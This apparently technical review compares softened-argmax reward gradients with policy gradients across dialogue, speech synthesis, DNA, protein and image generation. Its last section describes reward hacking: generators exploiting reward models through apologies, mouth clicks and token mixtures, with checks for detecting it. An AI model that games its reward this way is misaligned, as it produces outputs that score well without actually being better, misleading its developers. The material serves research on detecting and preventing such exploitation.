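Training on a learned reward through a Gumbel-softmax predates GRADE. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2023) used it in *Fantastic Rewards and How to Tame Them* for dialogue systems that help people book hotels, trains and restaurants. They used MultiWOZ 2.0, which has 8,438 training dialogues, and built both the dialogue model and the reward model from BART, a pretrained language model.

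The reward model was trained on rankings of several dialogues instead of pairs. One loss, RewardNet, matches each dialogue's share of the total predicted reward to its share of the total score. The other, RewardMLE, uses only the order and maximises the probability of the observed ranking. The scores came from automatic metrics, so the training used no human preferences.

The dialogue model's main loss multiplies the log-probability of each stored response by its reward. This loss needs no surrogate because the stored tokens are constants. Feng and colleagues then added the reward of a Gumbel-softmax response at τ = 1, with a weight of 0.1. The table shows averages over five random seeds. "Inform" is the percentage of dialogues in which the system offered a suitable place or service, and "success" is the percentage in which it also answered every request. The combined score is BLEU plus the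 mean of these two percentages.

| Training | Inform | Success | BLEU | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardNet | 92.77 | 84.28 | 17.74 | 106.27 |
| RewardNet with Gumbel-softmax | 92.63 | 84.32 | 18.35 | 106.83 |
| RewardMLE | 91.49 | 83.38 | 18.97 | 106.40 |
| RewardMLE with Gumbel-softmax | 93.09 | 83.90 | 18.04 | 106.54 |

Adding the Gumbel-softmax raised the combined score by 0.56 points with RewardNet, entirely through BLEU, and by 0.14 points with RewardMLE, where better task completion outweighed a 0.93-point drop in BLEU. Changing how RewardMLE turns rewards into probabilities produced a larger gain than adding the Gumbel-softmax, reaching 106.77 without it. Raising the Gumbel-softmax term's weight to 0.5 in the RewardNet version brought the score to about 107.2. Feng and colleagues also found that scores varied less between seeds with the Gumbel-softmax, most clearly for RewardMLE.

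The experiments compare the Gumbel-softmax with REINFORCE on a toy problem, and do not use REINFORCE to train the dialogue model. In the toy problem, a model chooses among 30 options whose rewards rise evenly from 0.501 to 0.533. With one sample per update, the Gumbel-softmax found the best option, while REINFORCE got stuck on a worse one. The variance of REINFORCE's gradient began at around 10⁻², while that of the Gumbel-softmax gradient stayed at around 10⁻⁶.

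Almost all of that difference comes from a missing baseline. Every reward is close to 0.5, so without a baseline each draw strongly reinforces whichever option it picks. At the start, when all options are equally likely, REINFORCE's average variance works out to 0.0086, in line with the reported value. Subtracting the mean reward of 0.517 lowers it to about 0.000003, close to the Gumbel-softmax's. The reward is also linear in the choice, and surrogates have the least bias in that case, as shown earlier. The toy problem gives good reason to use a baseline, but it doesn't show that a softened argmax beats a well-implemented policy gradient.

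### How much policy gradients already carry

A softened argmax can pass credit from later tokens back to earlier ones. Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* that policy gradients on a transformer already do much of this. If they are right, using a surrogate would add less.

"Softened Argmax Surrogates for Preference-Based Alignment Training" begins its argument with how a policy gradient treats a finished response. The loss is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities, weighted by the reward relative to a baseline. The log-probability of token 50 depends on the network's internal states at the first 49 positions, because attention reads them. Backpropagation therefore adjusts how the network computes those earlier states, even though it treats every token as a constant. A surrogate restores the only path that backpropagation leaves out,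 which runs from an earlier state to the token sampled there, and from that token's embedding to later positions.

Asadulaev and colleagues bound the size of the missing part at each step by

C √(H / log V)

where H is the entropy of the next-token distribution and V is the vocabulary size. The proof replaces the sampled token with a tempered softmax, whose Jacobian shrinks to zero as one token takes all the probability. Pretrained models are confident about most tokens, so the paper expects the missing part to be small over most of a response.

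The bound is hard to use in practice because its constant C contains the softmax temperature, the embedding norms and the network's sensitivity to its inputs, which must be measured before the bound can be calculated. The bound is also loose. When the odds between two tokens change from even to 99 to 1, the softmax Jacobian shrinks 25-fold but the bound shrinks only 3.5-fold. It also allows the largest gap where the model is undecided, which is where training has the most freedom to change the response.

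The word "missing" can also mislead, because the bound compares the policy gradient with the gradient of a softened model, which is itself an approximation. The policy gradient is an unbiased estimate of the true objective's gradient. In the two-token example from the previous section, where the chance of a reward of 1 is 12% after A and 88% after B, the policy gradient for the first token averages 0.5 × 0.12 × (−0.5) + 0.5 × 0.88 × 0.5 = 0.19. This is the correct value, which both surrogates missed. The policy gradient lacks detail in each sample, so the possible benefit of a surrogate is lower variance, which the hypothesis doesn't rule out.

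The paper's exact result requires the stronger assumption that an action is a continuous quantity plus noise from a fixed distribution. The policy gradient then equals, on average, the slope of the reward times the derivative of the action's centre. Tokens do not meet this assumption, because no reward is defined between "cat" and "dog" unless a network accepts mixtures of tokens.

The experiments don't test whether credit passes from later tokens to earlier ones, because each answer is only one token long. Asadulaev and colleagues took checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, saved every 50,000 steps from 50,000 to 1 million, and trained each for 10 to 30 steps of GRPO. The prompt contained one of the labels A, B, C and D, and the reward was the probability the model gave to the matching answer token.

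The paper predicts each checkpoint's gain from training using its gradients and remaining room for improvement. The predictions had a rank correlation of about 0.60 with the actual gains. Adding the checkpoint's initial reward gave a correlation of about 0.73 with the final reward, but some of that correlation is automatic because the final reward includes the initial one. With 20 checkpoints, a correlation of 0.60 is compatible with true values from roughly 0.2 to 0.8, before allowing for the similarity of neighbouring checkpoints. The paper describes its setup as partly toy-like.

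It also cites SofT-GRPO as a case in which direct backpropagation did better than reinforcement learning. But SofT-GRPO applies a policy gradient to logits with Gumbel noise (see the previous section), so it isn't evidence for replacing policy gradients.

### Longer responses, larger models and human preferences

No published experiment appears to have repeated GRADE's comparison using responses of several hundred tokens, a larger model, or a reward model trained on human preferences. Several papers from 2026 use reward gradients on text in other ways.

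The closest comparison with a policy gradient is the one by Han and colleagues, described in the previous section. It supports using gradients but doesn't test a softened argmax, because their critic bypasses the token choice.

*Reinforcement Learning via Value Gradient Flow* (2026) also avoids choosing tokens during optimization. It moves a response's embeddings, or the latent vector of a diffusion or flow model, along the reward model's gradient and converts the result into tokens only at the end. The paper cites the high variance of PPO-style training as a reason for this design.

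The straight-through search in *∇-Reasoner* is one of two methods that use reward gradients only at inference time. Its loss adds the response's negative log-likelihood under the language model to the negative reward, which discourages improbable text. The forward pass uses a single token at each position, so the loss gradient for each token vector stays the same until one of the tokens changes. Until then, the method reuses the stored gradient to update the logits without running the language model or the reward model again, which would not be possible with mixtures of tokens.

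*Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) uses the reward model's gradient to propose tokens that steer an uncertain response. It warns that these gradients "can be noisy or semantically inconsistent" for individual tokens, and adds a greedy selection step to exclude improbable or incoherent tokens. A training method that follows the same gradients does not have this selection step.

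*Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (2026) criticizes the use of both mixtures and straight-through gradients in language models that write by diffusion. Gradients need continuous inputs, but tokens are discrete, and this mismatch is worst early in generation, when the model is least certain of each token. If the same is true of models that write from left to right, surrogates are least reliable at uncertain positions, which is also where they could add the most according to the bound of Asadulaev and colleagues.

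## Results on speech, biological sequences and images

Outside free-form text, researchers have backpropagated reward gradients through a softened argmax to train speech generators, models that design DNA and proteins, and image generators. These experiments use larger systems or more thorough tests than GRADE, and most clearly improved the quantity they optimized. Only one compares the method with a policy gradient.

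### Why preference pairs work poorly for speech

Alibaba's CosyVoice speech generators turn text into sound in three stages. First, a language model predicts speech tokens, at 25 per second of audio in the latest version. A flow-matching network, a relative of a diffusion model, then converts the tokens into a map of frequencies over time, and a vocoder converts that map into a waveform. Preference training changes the first stage, the only one that resembles text generation.

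A developer building a preference pair has to run both candidates through all three stages before a listener or a speech recogniser can judge them. *Explore the Reinforcement Learning for the LLM based ASR and TTS system* reports that a training step with a batch of 128 took 16.7 seconds on eight A100 GPUs, and that the flow-matching stage took the largest share of that time.

*Differentiable Reward Optimization for LLM based TTS system* reports that different random seeds and sampling methods give very similar voices for the same text, which also makes it hard to label one candidate better than another. Word errors rarely distinguish the candidates either. At a word error rate of 1.5%, a ten-word sentence has no errors about 86% of the time, and five independent attempts are all error-free about 47% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent because they share mistakes, so ties should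 be even more common.

A recogniser that takes speech tokens as input solves both problems. Training then doesn't need the last two stages, and the recogniser's log-probability for the intended text can differ between two responses even when it transcribes both correctly. A policy gradient that used the same score would have both advantages.

### DiffRO and DPO on the same speech model

The 2025 method described earlier, which trains a speech generator on a recogniser's score through a Gumbel-softmax, is called DiffRO, short for differentiable reward optimization. Its reward is the log-probability of the intended text:

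R = Σ_n log P(Y_n | Y_1, …, Y_{n−1}, U)

Here U is the sequence of speech tokens and Y_n is the nth token of the text. If the recogniser gives each of ten words a probability of 0.9, the reward is −1.05. If one word's probability drops to 0.1, the reward falls to −3.25. The slope of log P is 1/P, so the reward is nine times as sensitive to the probability of the badly pronounced word as to that of any other word. One weakness is that the recogniser may give a predictable word a high probability even when the pronunciation is poor, because it also receives the correct preceding words.

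The main experiment started from CosyVoice 2, whose language model has half a billion parameters. The developers fine-tuned it on 4,000 Mandarin recordings from five speakers, then trained it further with either DPO or DiffRO on 10,000 texts, 90% of them Chinese or English. They also applied DiffRO to the original model. The table shows the error rate in percent when a separate recogniser transcribes the speech.

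| Model | Chinese | English | Hard Chinese | Japanese | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.56 | 2.75 | 6.91 | 9.13 | 7.43 |
| Original with DiffRO | 0.78 | 1.89 | 5.58 | 6.36 | 5.41 |
| Fine-tuned | 1.50 | 4.26 | 7.90 | 20.2 | 11.1 |
| Fine-tuned with DPO | 1.27 | 3.28 | 6.74 | 10.4 | 9.12 |
| Fine-tuned with DiffRO | 1.09 | 2.57 | 5.83 | 8.38 | 6.35 |

DiffRO made 13% to 30% fewer errors than DPO on every test set. Both methods' gains came partly from reversing the effects of fine-tuning on Mandarin, which had more than doubled the Japanese error rate. DPO reversed most of that increase, and DiffRO brought the rate slightly below the original model's. DiffRO also cut the Chinese error rate to half the original model's, even though fine-tuning had not raised it.

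The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gradient estimator, because the training signals also differed. For DPO, the developers synthesised each text five times and picked the pairs by both word errors and similarity to the speaker's voice. DiffRO trained on recognition alone, which is all the table reports. Both methods used β = 0.1 and the same learning rate, but the effect of β depends on the scale of the reward, so the same value may let one model drift further than the other. In DiffRO's favour, the recognisers used to evaluate the speech, Paraformer and Whisper, did not supply its reward.

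A version with several rewards also trained the generator to express a requested emotion. In Chinese, the share of "sad" samples that an emotion classifier recognised rose from 52% to 76%, and the generator learned to add sobs, laughter and breaths without any emotion-labelled speech in this training stage. But the same classifier had supplied the emotion labels for training the reward model, so the generator learned to produce what the classifier responds to, which may differ from what listeners hear. The extra rewards also reduced accuracy somewhat, with error rates of 3.43% in English and 6.41% on hard Chinese. Control over audio quality was weaker because the later stages undid much of the change in the tokens. The next section covers this mismatch.

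### CosyVoice 3

*CosyVoice 3* applied DiffRO to models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, pretrained on a million hours of speech in nine languages. The KL penalty is computed over every possible token, whereas many reinforcement learning methods estimate it from the sampled tokens alone, which adds noise.

The table gives error rates in percent before the slash and speaker similarity after it. Speaker similarity is a speaker-recognition model's score for how closely the voice matches a reference recording.

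| Speech | Chinese | English | Hard Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human recordings | 1.26 / 0.755 | 2.14 / 0.734 | Not reported |
| 0.5 billion parameters | 1.16 / 0.780 | 2.02 / 0.718 | 6.08 / 0.758 |
| The same with DiffRO | 0.75 / 0.774 | 1.76 / 0.695 | 5.09 / 0.750 |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 1.12 / 0.781 | 2.21 / 0.720 | 5.83 / 0.758 |
| The same with DiffRO | 0.71 / 0.775 | 1.45 / 0.695 | 5.66 / 0.750 |

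DiffRO reduced errors in all six comparisons, but also reduced speaker similarity in all six. The paper reports 12% to 35% fewer errors, but the reduction was only 3% for the larger model on hard Chinese. After DiffRO, the recognisers made fewer mistakes on synthetic speech than on human recordings. At that level, a lower error rate probably reflects how well the speech suits a recogniser more than how clear it is to a listener.

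A harder benchmark with noisy reference recordings left more room for improvement. DiffRO lowered the error rate for both model sizes in all nine languages, by between 23% and 74%. It also helped in all 24 tests where the model spoke one language in a voice recorded in another. For a Chinese voice speaking Korean, the smaller model's error rate fell from 41.0% to 16.9%. Similarity sometimes fell more on this benchmark. On hard English sentences, applying DiffRO to the older CosyVoice 2 lowered the error rate from 11.96% to 10.25%, but also lowered similarity from 66.7 to 62.4 on a scale of 100.

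The Korean baseline is uncertain. For CosyVoice 2 without DiffRO, *CosyVoice 3* lists a Korean error rate of 19.7%, while the paper on DiffRO lists 7.43%, although their Japanese figures agree exactly. *CosyVoice 3* also includes a listening test with ten native speakers, but the test compares model generations and sizes, not versions with and without DiffRO.

### DiffRO beside a policy gradient

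The September 2025 study of reinforcement learning for speech, by an overlapping team, compared DiffRO with GRPO, the group-based policy gradient method. Both started from CosyVoice 2 and trained on Chinese and English texts from the same public collection. GRPO sampled eight responses per text.

| Training | Chinese errors | Chinese similarity | English errors | English similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
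| None | 4.28 | 77.64 | 6.07 | 70.87 |
| GRPO | 3.71 | 77.26 | 5.97 | 70.26 |
| DiffRO | 3.42 | 77.00 | 5.69 | 70.01 |
| Both | 3.78 | 77.04 | 6.24 | 70.13 |
| Both, with DiffRO on above-average responses only | 3.38 | 76.73 | 5.40 | 69.97 |
| The same plus a duration reward | 3.33 | 77.37 | 5.28 | 70.41 |

DiffRO made fewer errors than GRPO in both languages, and its voices were slightly less similar to the reference. The English differences of 0.1 to 0.3 points could easily be chance, because the benchmark has 500 samples per language and the study reports one result per setting. DiffRO's English gain was much smaller than in *CosyVoice 3*, where it lowered the error rate of the same base model by a quarter.

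The two methods again learned from different scores. GRPO's reward was the recogniser's accuracy, which is the same for every response that the recogniser transcribes perfectly. If it transcribes all eight responses perfectly, none scores above average and the reward provides no gradient. DiffRO used the log-probability, which still distinguishes between such responses. Training GRPO on the log-probability would have shown how much of DiffRO's advantage came from the gradient through the tokens.

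The methods differed more clearly in stability. All of them improved on the starting model in the first 1,000 steps, but GRPO deteriorated rapidly after about 1,500, while DiffRO stayed stable for longer.

Combining the methods directly was worse than using DiffRO alone. The team traced this to responses where the model repeated tokens and never predicted the end of the speech. A gradient that adjusts the tokens of such responses can't remove the repetition, and computing DiffRO's loss on them did harm. Restricting that loss to above-average responses fixed the problem. Training on a recogniser's score also tends to slow the speech down, so the duration reward then helped by penalising responses whose length differed from the group's median. A further reward for varied tokens and pitch didn't help on these measures, though the team reports that it did best in a subjective evaluation.

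### DRAKES on DNA and proteins

Wang and colleagues (2024) used a method called DRAKES in the DNA experiments whose truncation results appeared earlier. At each diffusion step, the model gives every masked position a probability of staying masked and a probability of becoming each letter.

DRAKES draws a Gumbel-softmax mixture of these outcomes. A position might become 70% mask, 20% A and 10% G. The model takes this mixture as input at the next step, and the new probabilities are the average of those each component would produce, weighted by its share. Repeating this gives a differentiable path from the masked sequence to the finished one. Wang and colleagues switch to the straight-through version at the last step, which they report improved the results.

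The published algorithm adds Gumbel noise to the probabilities, but the Gumbel-max trick requires adding it to their logarithms. With two outcomes at 99% and 1%, a reimplementation that copied this step would select the first only 73% of the time.

The objective is the reward minus α times a KL term, which compares the trained and original models' rates of change along the whole path. Wang and colleagues prove that the ideal solution has the same exponential form as the optimal policy behind DPO, with α in place of β.

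The DNA task is to design 200-letter sequences that strongly activate genes in a line of liver cells. A laboratory dataset of about 700,000 sequences was used to train the diffusion model and two reward models, one for training and one for evaluation. Results in the table are averaged over three random seeds. TDS leaves the model unchanged and steers it during generation, while CFG trains a model on activity labels and then generates sequences with the label set to high activity. The last column is the log-likelihood under the original model.

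| Method | Predicted activity | Predicted accessible | Correlation with natural sequences | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.17 | 1.5% | −0.061 | −261 |
| TDS | 4.64 | 45.3% | 0.848 | −257 |
| CFG | 5.04 | 92.1% | 0.746 | −265 |
| DRAKES without KL | 6.44 | 82.5% | 0.307 | −281 |
| DRAKES | 5.61 | 92.5% | 0.887 | −264 |

DRAKES generated DNA sequences that stayed close to natural ones and had higher predicted activity than those from either alternative. Removing the KL term raised predicted activity further but lowered predicted accessibility and made the sequences less like natural DNA.

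The strength of this effect is puzzling. The KL can't exceed the average negative log-likelihood of the trained model's sequences under the original model, which is about 281 for the model trained without the penalty. With α = 0.001, the penalty would therefore lower that model's objective by at most about 0.28, but dropping it raised activity by 0.83. The unpenalised model thus seems to score higher even on the stated objective, which includes the penalty. Either the code weights the penalty more heavily than α suggests, or 1,000 updates were too few for the penalised model to reach its optimum.

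For proteins, the model receives a three-dimensional shape and proposes a chain of amino acids that should fold into it. The reward is predicted stability. Wang and colleagues count a design as a success if one model predicts that it is more stable than the natural protein and another predicts that it folds close to the target shape. DRAKES raised the success rate from 34.4% to 78.6%, while the best steering method reached 63.6%. DRAKES's designs were almost as varied as the original model's. Without the KL term, every design passed the stability test, but only 34.1% were predicted to fold close to the target shape. The evaluation covered only 12 natural proteins, for which the reward model's predictions had a correlation of 0.685 with measured stability.

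The temperature schedule made little difference. Wang and colleagues lowered τ over the steps of each generation because they reasoned that the model is less certain early on. A constant τ did slightly better than the schedule on both proteins, with a success rate of 80.3%, and DNA, with a predicted activity of 5.89.

These experiments include no policy gradient. Wang and colleagues evaluated the results only with computer predictions and left laboratory tests to future work. In a short text experiment, they trained a small diffusion language model to write 20 tokens that a classifier would rate as non-toxic. The mean score rose from 7.00 to 10.04, against 9.82 for the best steering method. The only measure was the reward model's own score, so the result doesn't show whether the text remained readable.

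### Reward training for image generators

In 2025, Tang, Zhang and colleagues followed DRAKES with a method that uses straight-through gradients to guide the generation of biological sequences. *Soft-Di[M]O* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses soft embeddings without noise to train image generators on learned rewards.

Their generators produce an image as a grid or list of discrete tokens, which a decoder network turns into pixels. Zhu and colleagues begin with a one-step generator, which copies a slower diffusion model but predicts all the tokens at once. They feed the decoder a soft embedding at each position, pass the resulting image to the reward models and backpropagate through the whole chain. Because generation takes only one step, the gradient doesn't multiply from token to token as it does in a language model.

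The reward combined CLIP, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, with ImageReward, a model trained on human preferences. This makes the experiment closer to preference-based alignment than the speech and biology studies are. The evaluation measures in the table are GenEval, which checks whether the image contains the requested objects, numbers, colours and positions, and HPS, another learned model of human preference.

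| Generator | GenEval | HPS |
|---|---|---|
| Meissonic, 32 steps | 0.46 | 29.63 |
| One-step copy | 0.43 | 28.59 |
| One-step copy with reward training | 0.53 | 32.35 |
| MaskGen-L, 16 steps | 0.48 | 27.60 |
| One-step copy | 0.42 | 27.14 |
| One-step copy with reward training | 0.51 | 29.38 |

Both copies outperformed the slower models they came from. The gain in GenEval was uneven. For the copy of Meissonic, the score rose from 0.53 to 0.75 on prompts with two objects and from 0.22 to 0.39 on counting, but only from 0.07 to 0.10 on placing objects correctly.

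Meissonic had already been fine-tuned on human preferences, and its copy needed only the reward loss. For MaskGen-L, training on the reward alone produced over-saturated images, so Zhu and colleagues kept the original copying loss, which acts much like a KL penalty towards a reference model.

They also optimised the generator's input embeddings separately for each prompt at inference time, which raised the MaskGen-L copy's GenEval score from 0.51 to 0.63. HPS also rose to 31.95, but this gain means less because the method used HPS to select the final images.

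The study compares soft embeddings with the straight-through Gumbel-softmax in adversarial training, where a second network tries to tell generated images from real ones. Soft embeddings gave a better FID throughout that run. The study doesn't compare them with any other gradient for reward training. Soft embeddings suit one-step generators because most of the randomness in these generators comes from the input. Their output distributions are therefore highly concentrated, which keeps the gap in reward described earlier small.

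### What free-form text lacks

A small vocabulary makes the surrogate easier to check. DNA has 4 letters and proteins have 20 amino acids, so the substitution test described earlier can cover every option at a position. But a small vocabulary isn't essential, since both image generators in the table choose among 8,192 tokens.

The effect of a single token may be more important. Zhu and colleagues point out that an image often looks similar after some of its tokens change, whereas changing one word can make a sentence false or ungrammatical. If nearby image tokens produce similar pictures, the reward probably changes gradually between them, so its slope at one token predicts the effect of switching to another. In text, replacing "now" with "not" can reverse the meaning of an answer, and the reward model's slope at "now" may not reflect this.

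Length is also fixed in most of these tasks. The DNA sequences have 200 letters, the target shape determines a protein's length, and the image generators produce either 128 or 4,096 tokens, so the model never has to learn from the surrogate gradient when to stop. The exception is speech, where the responses that disrupted DiffRO were the ones that failed to stop.

The reward models are unusually compatible with their generators. The speech recogniser accepts the generator's own tokens, and the DNA reward models learned from laboratory measurements of sequences in the same four-letter alphabet. In image generation, the decoder outputs pixels, a common format that text networks lack, so any differentiable model that accepts pixels can supply the reward without a vocabulary mismatch.

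Most of the targets can also be checked without asking people what they prefer. A second speech recogniser can test whether the speech matches the intended text, and a laboratory can measure whether a protein is stable. The helpfulness and honesty of an answer have no comparable measurement, and a reward model trained on human comparisons only estimates them.

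## Detecting and preventing exploitation of the reward model

Training can raise the score a reward model gives without improving the output, a problem researchers call reward exploitation or reward hacking. In one example from *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model for text had learned to score responses highly if they contained apologies, and the language model kept exploiting this until training collapsed. A reward model that is accurate on average can still fail this way because, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains, optimisation can concentrate on the responses whose scores are far too high.

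### An exact gradient of a flawed reward

Exploitation comes from an error in the reward itself, not from estimator bias, so an exact gradient doesn't prevent it. Suppose the reward model wrongly gives token C in the three-token example a score of 1.5, when people would give it 0.1. The exact derivative of the average reward with respect to C's logit is then 0.074 instead of the −0.026 that people's scores would produce, so training raises a logit that it should lower.

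The table shows the result of perfect training for several values of the KL penalty weight β, calculated from the earlier formula for the optimal logits.

| β | KL | Average score from the reward model | Average score from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0.545 | 0.436 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.752 | 0.496 |
| 0.7 | 0.22 | 0.849 | 0.504 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.974 | 0.491 |
| 0.3 | 1.06 | 1.212 | 0.391 |
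| 0.1 | 2.48 | 1.493 | 0.109 |

A little training helps, because it also moves probability from A to B. The average score people give peaks at a KL of about 0.2 and falls below its starting value by a KL of 1, while the reward model's score keeps rising. A better gradient estimate would bring training closer to these values, including the human scores below the starting value.

### What a direct gradient adds

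A direct gradient gives feedback on tokens the model has not sampled, and this feedback can push the model towards changes that no reader would value. A policy gradient can reinforce a flaw only after the model has sampled it.

If the reward is linear, the direct gradient and the policy gradient push an overrated token up by the same amount on average, but the policy gradient does so in rare, large updates. AdamW's rescaling, described earlier, favours small, steady updates. If the model samples the token in 1% of training steps, the direct gradient moves a parameter that affects only this token about ten times as fast as the policy gradient does.

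A direct gradient can also exploit many small flaws in the reward model at once. If replacing one token at each of 100 positions raises the score by 0.01 per position, a single backward pass identifies all 100 changes, which together add a full point. A policy gradient has to detect each 0.01 gain within the noise of the whole response's reward.

Passing mixtures forward also lets the model exploit the reward model with inputs that no real text contains. In the earlier example of an overrated mixture, the best mixture scored 1.34, although no single token scored above 0.9. Zheng and colleagues argue that Gumbel noise keeps mixtures closer to the distribution of real tokens than Gaussian or Dirichlet noise does. This reduces the risk, but only the straight-through version removes mixtures from the reward model's input.

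There is little controlled evidence that direct gradients cause more exploitation. *Advantage Weighted Matching* (2025), which studies image generators, states that they carry a higher risk, and *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites the same idea as a hypothesis from earlier work. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) provides a comparison on text, training a language model to be more certain of its own output. Optimising the certainty score directly raised accuracy at first but ended in collapse, while a policy gradient on the same score stayed stable. This result applies only partly to a frozen reward model, because the language model can raise its certainty score by changing its own probabilities, without changing any text.

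Other results favor direct reward gradients. *FewStepRL* (2026) recommends them for fast image generators wherever computing resources allow, because the two methods that used them reached the highest training rewards in its mixed-reward experiments. However, a high training reward doesn't rule out exploitation. In the speech comparison described earlier, *Explore the Reinforcement Learning for the LLM based ASR and TTS system* found that the policy gradient method GRPO deteriorated sooner than the direct gradient.

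Reward exploitation also occurs with policy gradients. In *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody* (2025), GRPO gave a speech generator the lowest character error rate of all the variants tested, but made its pitch so monotone that listeners found it unnatural. Adding a reward for speaker similarity made outputs too long, and they often never ended.

### Clicks and harsh plosives in emotional speech

*RRPO* describes using DiffRO, which trains through a softened argmax, to make CosyVoice 2 express emotions more strongly. The generator learned to exploit the reward model, an emotion classifier, by adding mouth clicks and harsh plosives, the bursts of air in sounds such as "p" and "t". These noises raised the classifier's score but made the speech sound worse.

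Twenty native Mandarin speakers rated samples of 50 sentences, ten for each of five emotions, on a scale from 1 to 5. The table gives average ratings with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Emotional expression | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice 2 | 3.27 ± 0.09 | 3.65 ± 0.06 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.52 ± 0.06 | 3.72 ± 0.07 |
| DiffRO | 3.65 ± 0.11 | 3.61 ± 0.13 |
| RRPO | 3.78 ± 0.08 | 3.81 ± 0.09 |

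DiffRO's speech was more emotional than the fine-tuned model's and apparently less natural, which fits the developers' account. But if the ratings are independent, the difference in naturalness is −0.11 ± 0.15, so it could be chance. RRPO's advantage over DiffRO is better supported, at 0.20 ± 0.16. The same listeners rated all the models, so a paired analysis might give narrower intervals, but the paper doesn't report one. It also gives no count of clicks and no reward scores for the trained generators, so the claim that clicks earned the reward rests on the developers' observation.

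### Repairing the reward model

RRPO keeps DiffRO's gradient and changes only the reward model. The developers fine-tuned its emotion classifier on 10,000 recordings of one male speaker, which people had labelled with five emotions. They added three techniques to make the classifier harder to exploit.

Label smoothing lowers the target for the labelled emotion from 100% to (1 − ε) + ε/K and raises the target for each other emotion from 0% to ε/K. With K = 5 emotions and ε = 0.1, the targets are 92% and 2%. RRPO also uses the negative of the smoothed loss as the generator's reward, so the reward peaks when the classifier gives the requested emotion a probability of 92% and falls if that probability rises further.

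The second technique adjusts the loudness of a segment from one recording and adds it to another. The segment is at most half as long as the recording it is added to. The loss then combines the two recordings' labels, with weights that depend on the segment's length and energy. This trains the classifier to change its prediction gradually as the added sound gets longer or louder. Without such training, a short click might be enough to switch the prediction.

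Adversarial training changes the classifier's internal representation h in the direction that increases the loss fastest:

δ = 0.5 · ∇L / ‖∇L‖

The classifier then trains on h + δ with the original label, at half the weight of the main loss. This makes it less sensitive to small changes found by direct gradient methods, but doesn't guarantee robustness to changes larger than 0.5.

The ablation adds these techniques one at a time and measures how often the classifier recognises emotions in three public collections of recordings.

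| Reward model | IEMOCAP (English) | MER2023 (Chinese) | ESD (Chinese) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original from DiffRO | 66.0% | 50.9% | 64.4% |
| With label smoothing | 66.8% | 51.4% | 72.8% |
| With sample mixing as well | 69.1% | 52.7% | 82.3% |
| With adversarial training as well | 68.0% | 54.8% | 81.7% |

Sample mixing brought the largest gains on IEMOCAP and ESD, while adversarial training helped only on MER2023. The effect of label smoothing is unclear. The 66.0% in the first row matches the figure in the original DiffRO paper, which suggests that this model was not fine-tuned on the 10,000 recordings. If so, the second row reflects the new data as well as label smoothing.

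More importantly, the ablation tests the classifiers only on recordings of people, which contain few of the artefacts a generator might produce. It doesn't test generators trained with those classifiers, so it can't show which technique reduced the clicks.

In *HPRO*, Nie, Xing and colleagues (2026) argue that a more robust reward model leaves a deeper problem unsolved, because the same speech tokens carry both the words and the emotion. They train with straight-through Gumbel-softmax tokens and separate rewards for content and style. Removing the content rewards raised the word error rate from 4.02% to 13.61%. Although the remaining rewards were all for emotion, emotional similarity, which an external model measured on the finished audio, also fell from 0.672 to 0.584. This was below the 0.641 that the fine-tuned model scored before any reward training.

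A simulated version of DiffRO that kept a speech recogniser's reward avoided this failure, with an error rate of 4.35% and a similarity of 0.662. A second reward that is easy to verify can therefore prevent much of the damage.

Research on image generators offers other fixes. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) flattens the reward model for four methods that backpropagate its gradient. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, a survey by Liu, He and Li (2026), describes penalties for outputs on which the reward model is uncertain, an extra reward model that detects artefacts, and a loss that keeps the generator's probability high on real data. One project tested this loss with over a million GPU hours of training and 10,000 human evaluations. For text, the loss is ordinary next-token training, so it needs no surrogate.

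### Noisy tokens and clean audio

A different mismatch arises when the reward model scores an intermediate form of the output. *Differentiable Reward Optimization for LLM based TTS system* tested this by training the generator to produce audio at a chosen quality level from 1 to 5, including low levels. The reward was the reward model's log-probability of the target level given the speech tokens.

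| Target | Score from the tokens | Score from the audio | Score after re-encoding the audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.82 | 3.84 | 3.88 |
| 2 | 2.20 | 3.77 | 3.47 |
| 3 | 3.14 | 3.81 | 3.66 |
| 4 | 3.96 | 3.86 | 3.92 |

With a target of 2, the score from the tokens fell by 1.62 points, but the finished audio's score fell by only 0.07. The developers attribute this to the flow-matching network and the vocoder, which had trained on clean audio and removed most of the noise that the tokens encoded. The same mechanism can hide a lack of improvement. With a target of 4, the token score rose by 0.14 and the audio score by 0.02.

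For the last column, the developers converted the finished audio back into tokens and scored those with the reward model. With a target of 2, this score fell by 0.41, about a quarter of the original drop, so some of the change remained in the audio. It is unclear whether listeners would hear it, because the audio scores came from an automatic predictor, DNSMOS.

### Checks during training

Five checks cover different kinds of exploitation:

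| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Score from a held-out reward model | Flaws of the training reward model alone | Flaws that both models share |
| Score of the decoded and re-encoded output | Gains that exist only in the generator's own tokens | Flaws that survive in the finished text or audio |
| Human ratings | Any fault that people notice, including shared flaws | Small differences and rare failures |
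| Reward plotted against KL | Large drift for little reward | Exploitation close to the reference model |
| Soft score minus hard score | Gains from mixtures of tokens | Flaws in the scores of single tokens |

The gap between soft and hard scores can help detect exploitation only if training uses mixtures in the forward pass. With a straight-through method, the gap is always zero, whether or not the policy is exploiting the reward model.

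Re-encoding a response means decoding it into a plain string, tokenizing it again and scoring the result. This can change the score even when the generator produced a single token at each position. For example, a generator might produce "unhappy" as "un" and "happy", although the tokenizer would normally use one token. Such splits are rare in the reward model's training data, so its scores for them may be too high.

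A held-out reward model should differ from the training reward model in both its data and its random seed. If annotators tended to prefer apologetic answers, for example, two models trained on their comparisons would probably both favor such answers. A held-out model also stops being independent once developers use it repeatedly to choose checkpoints.

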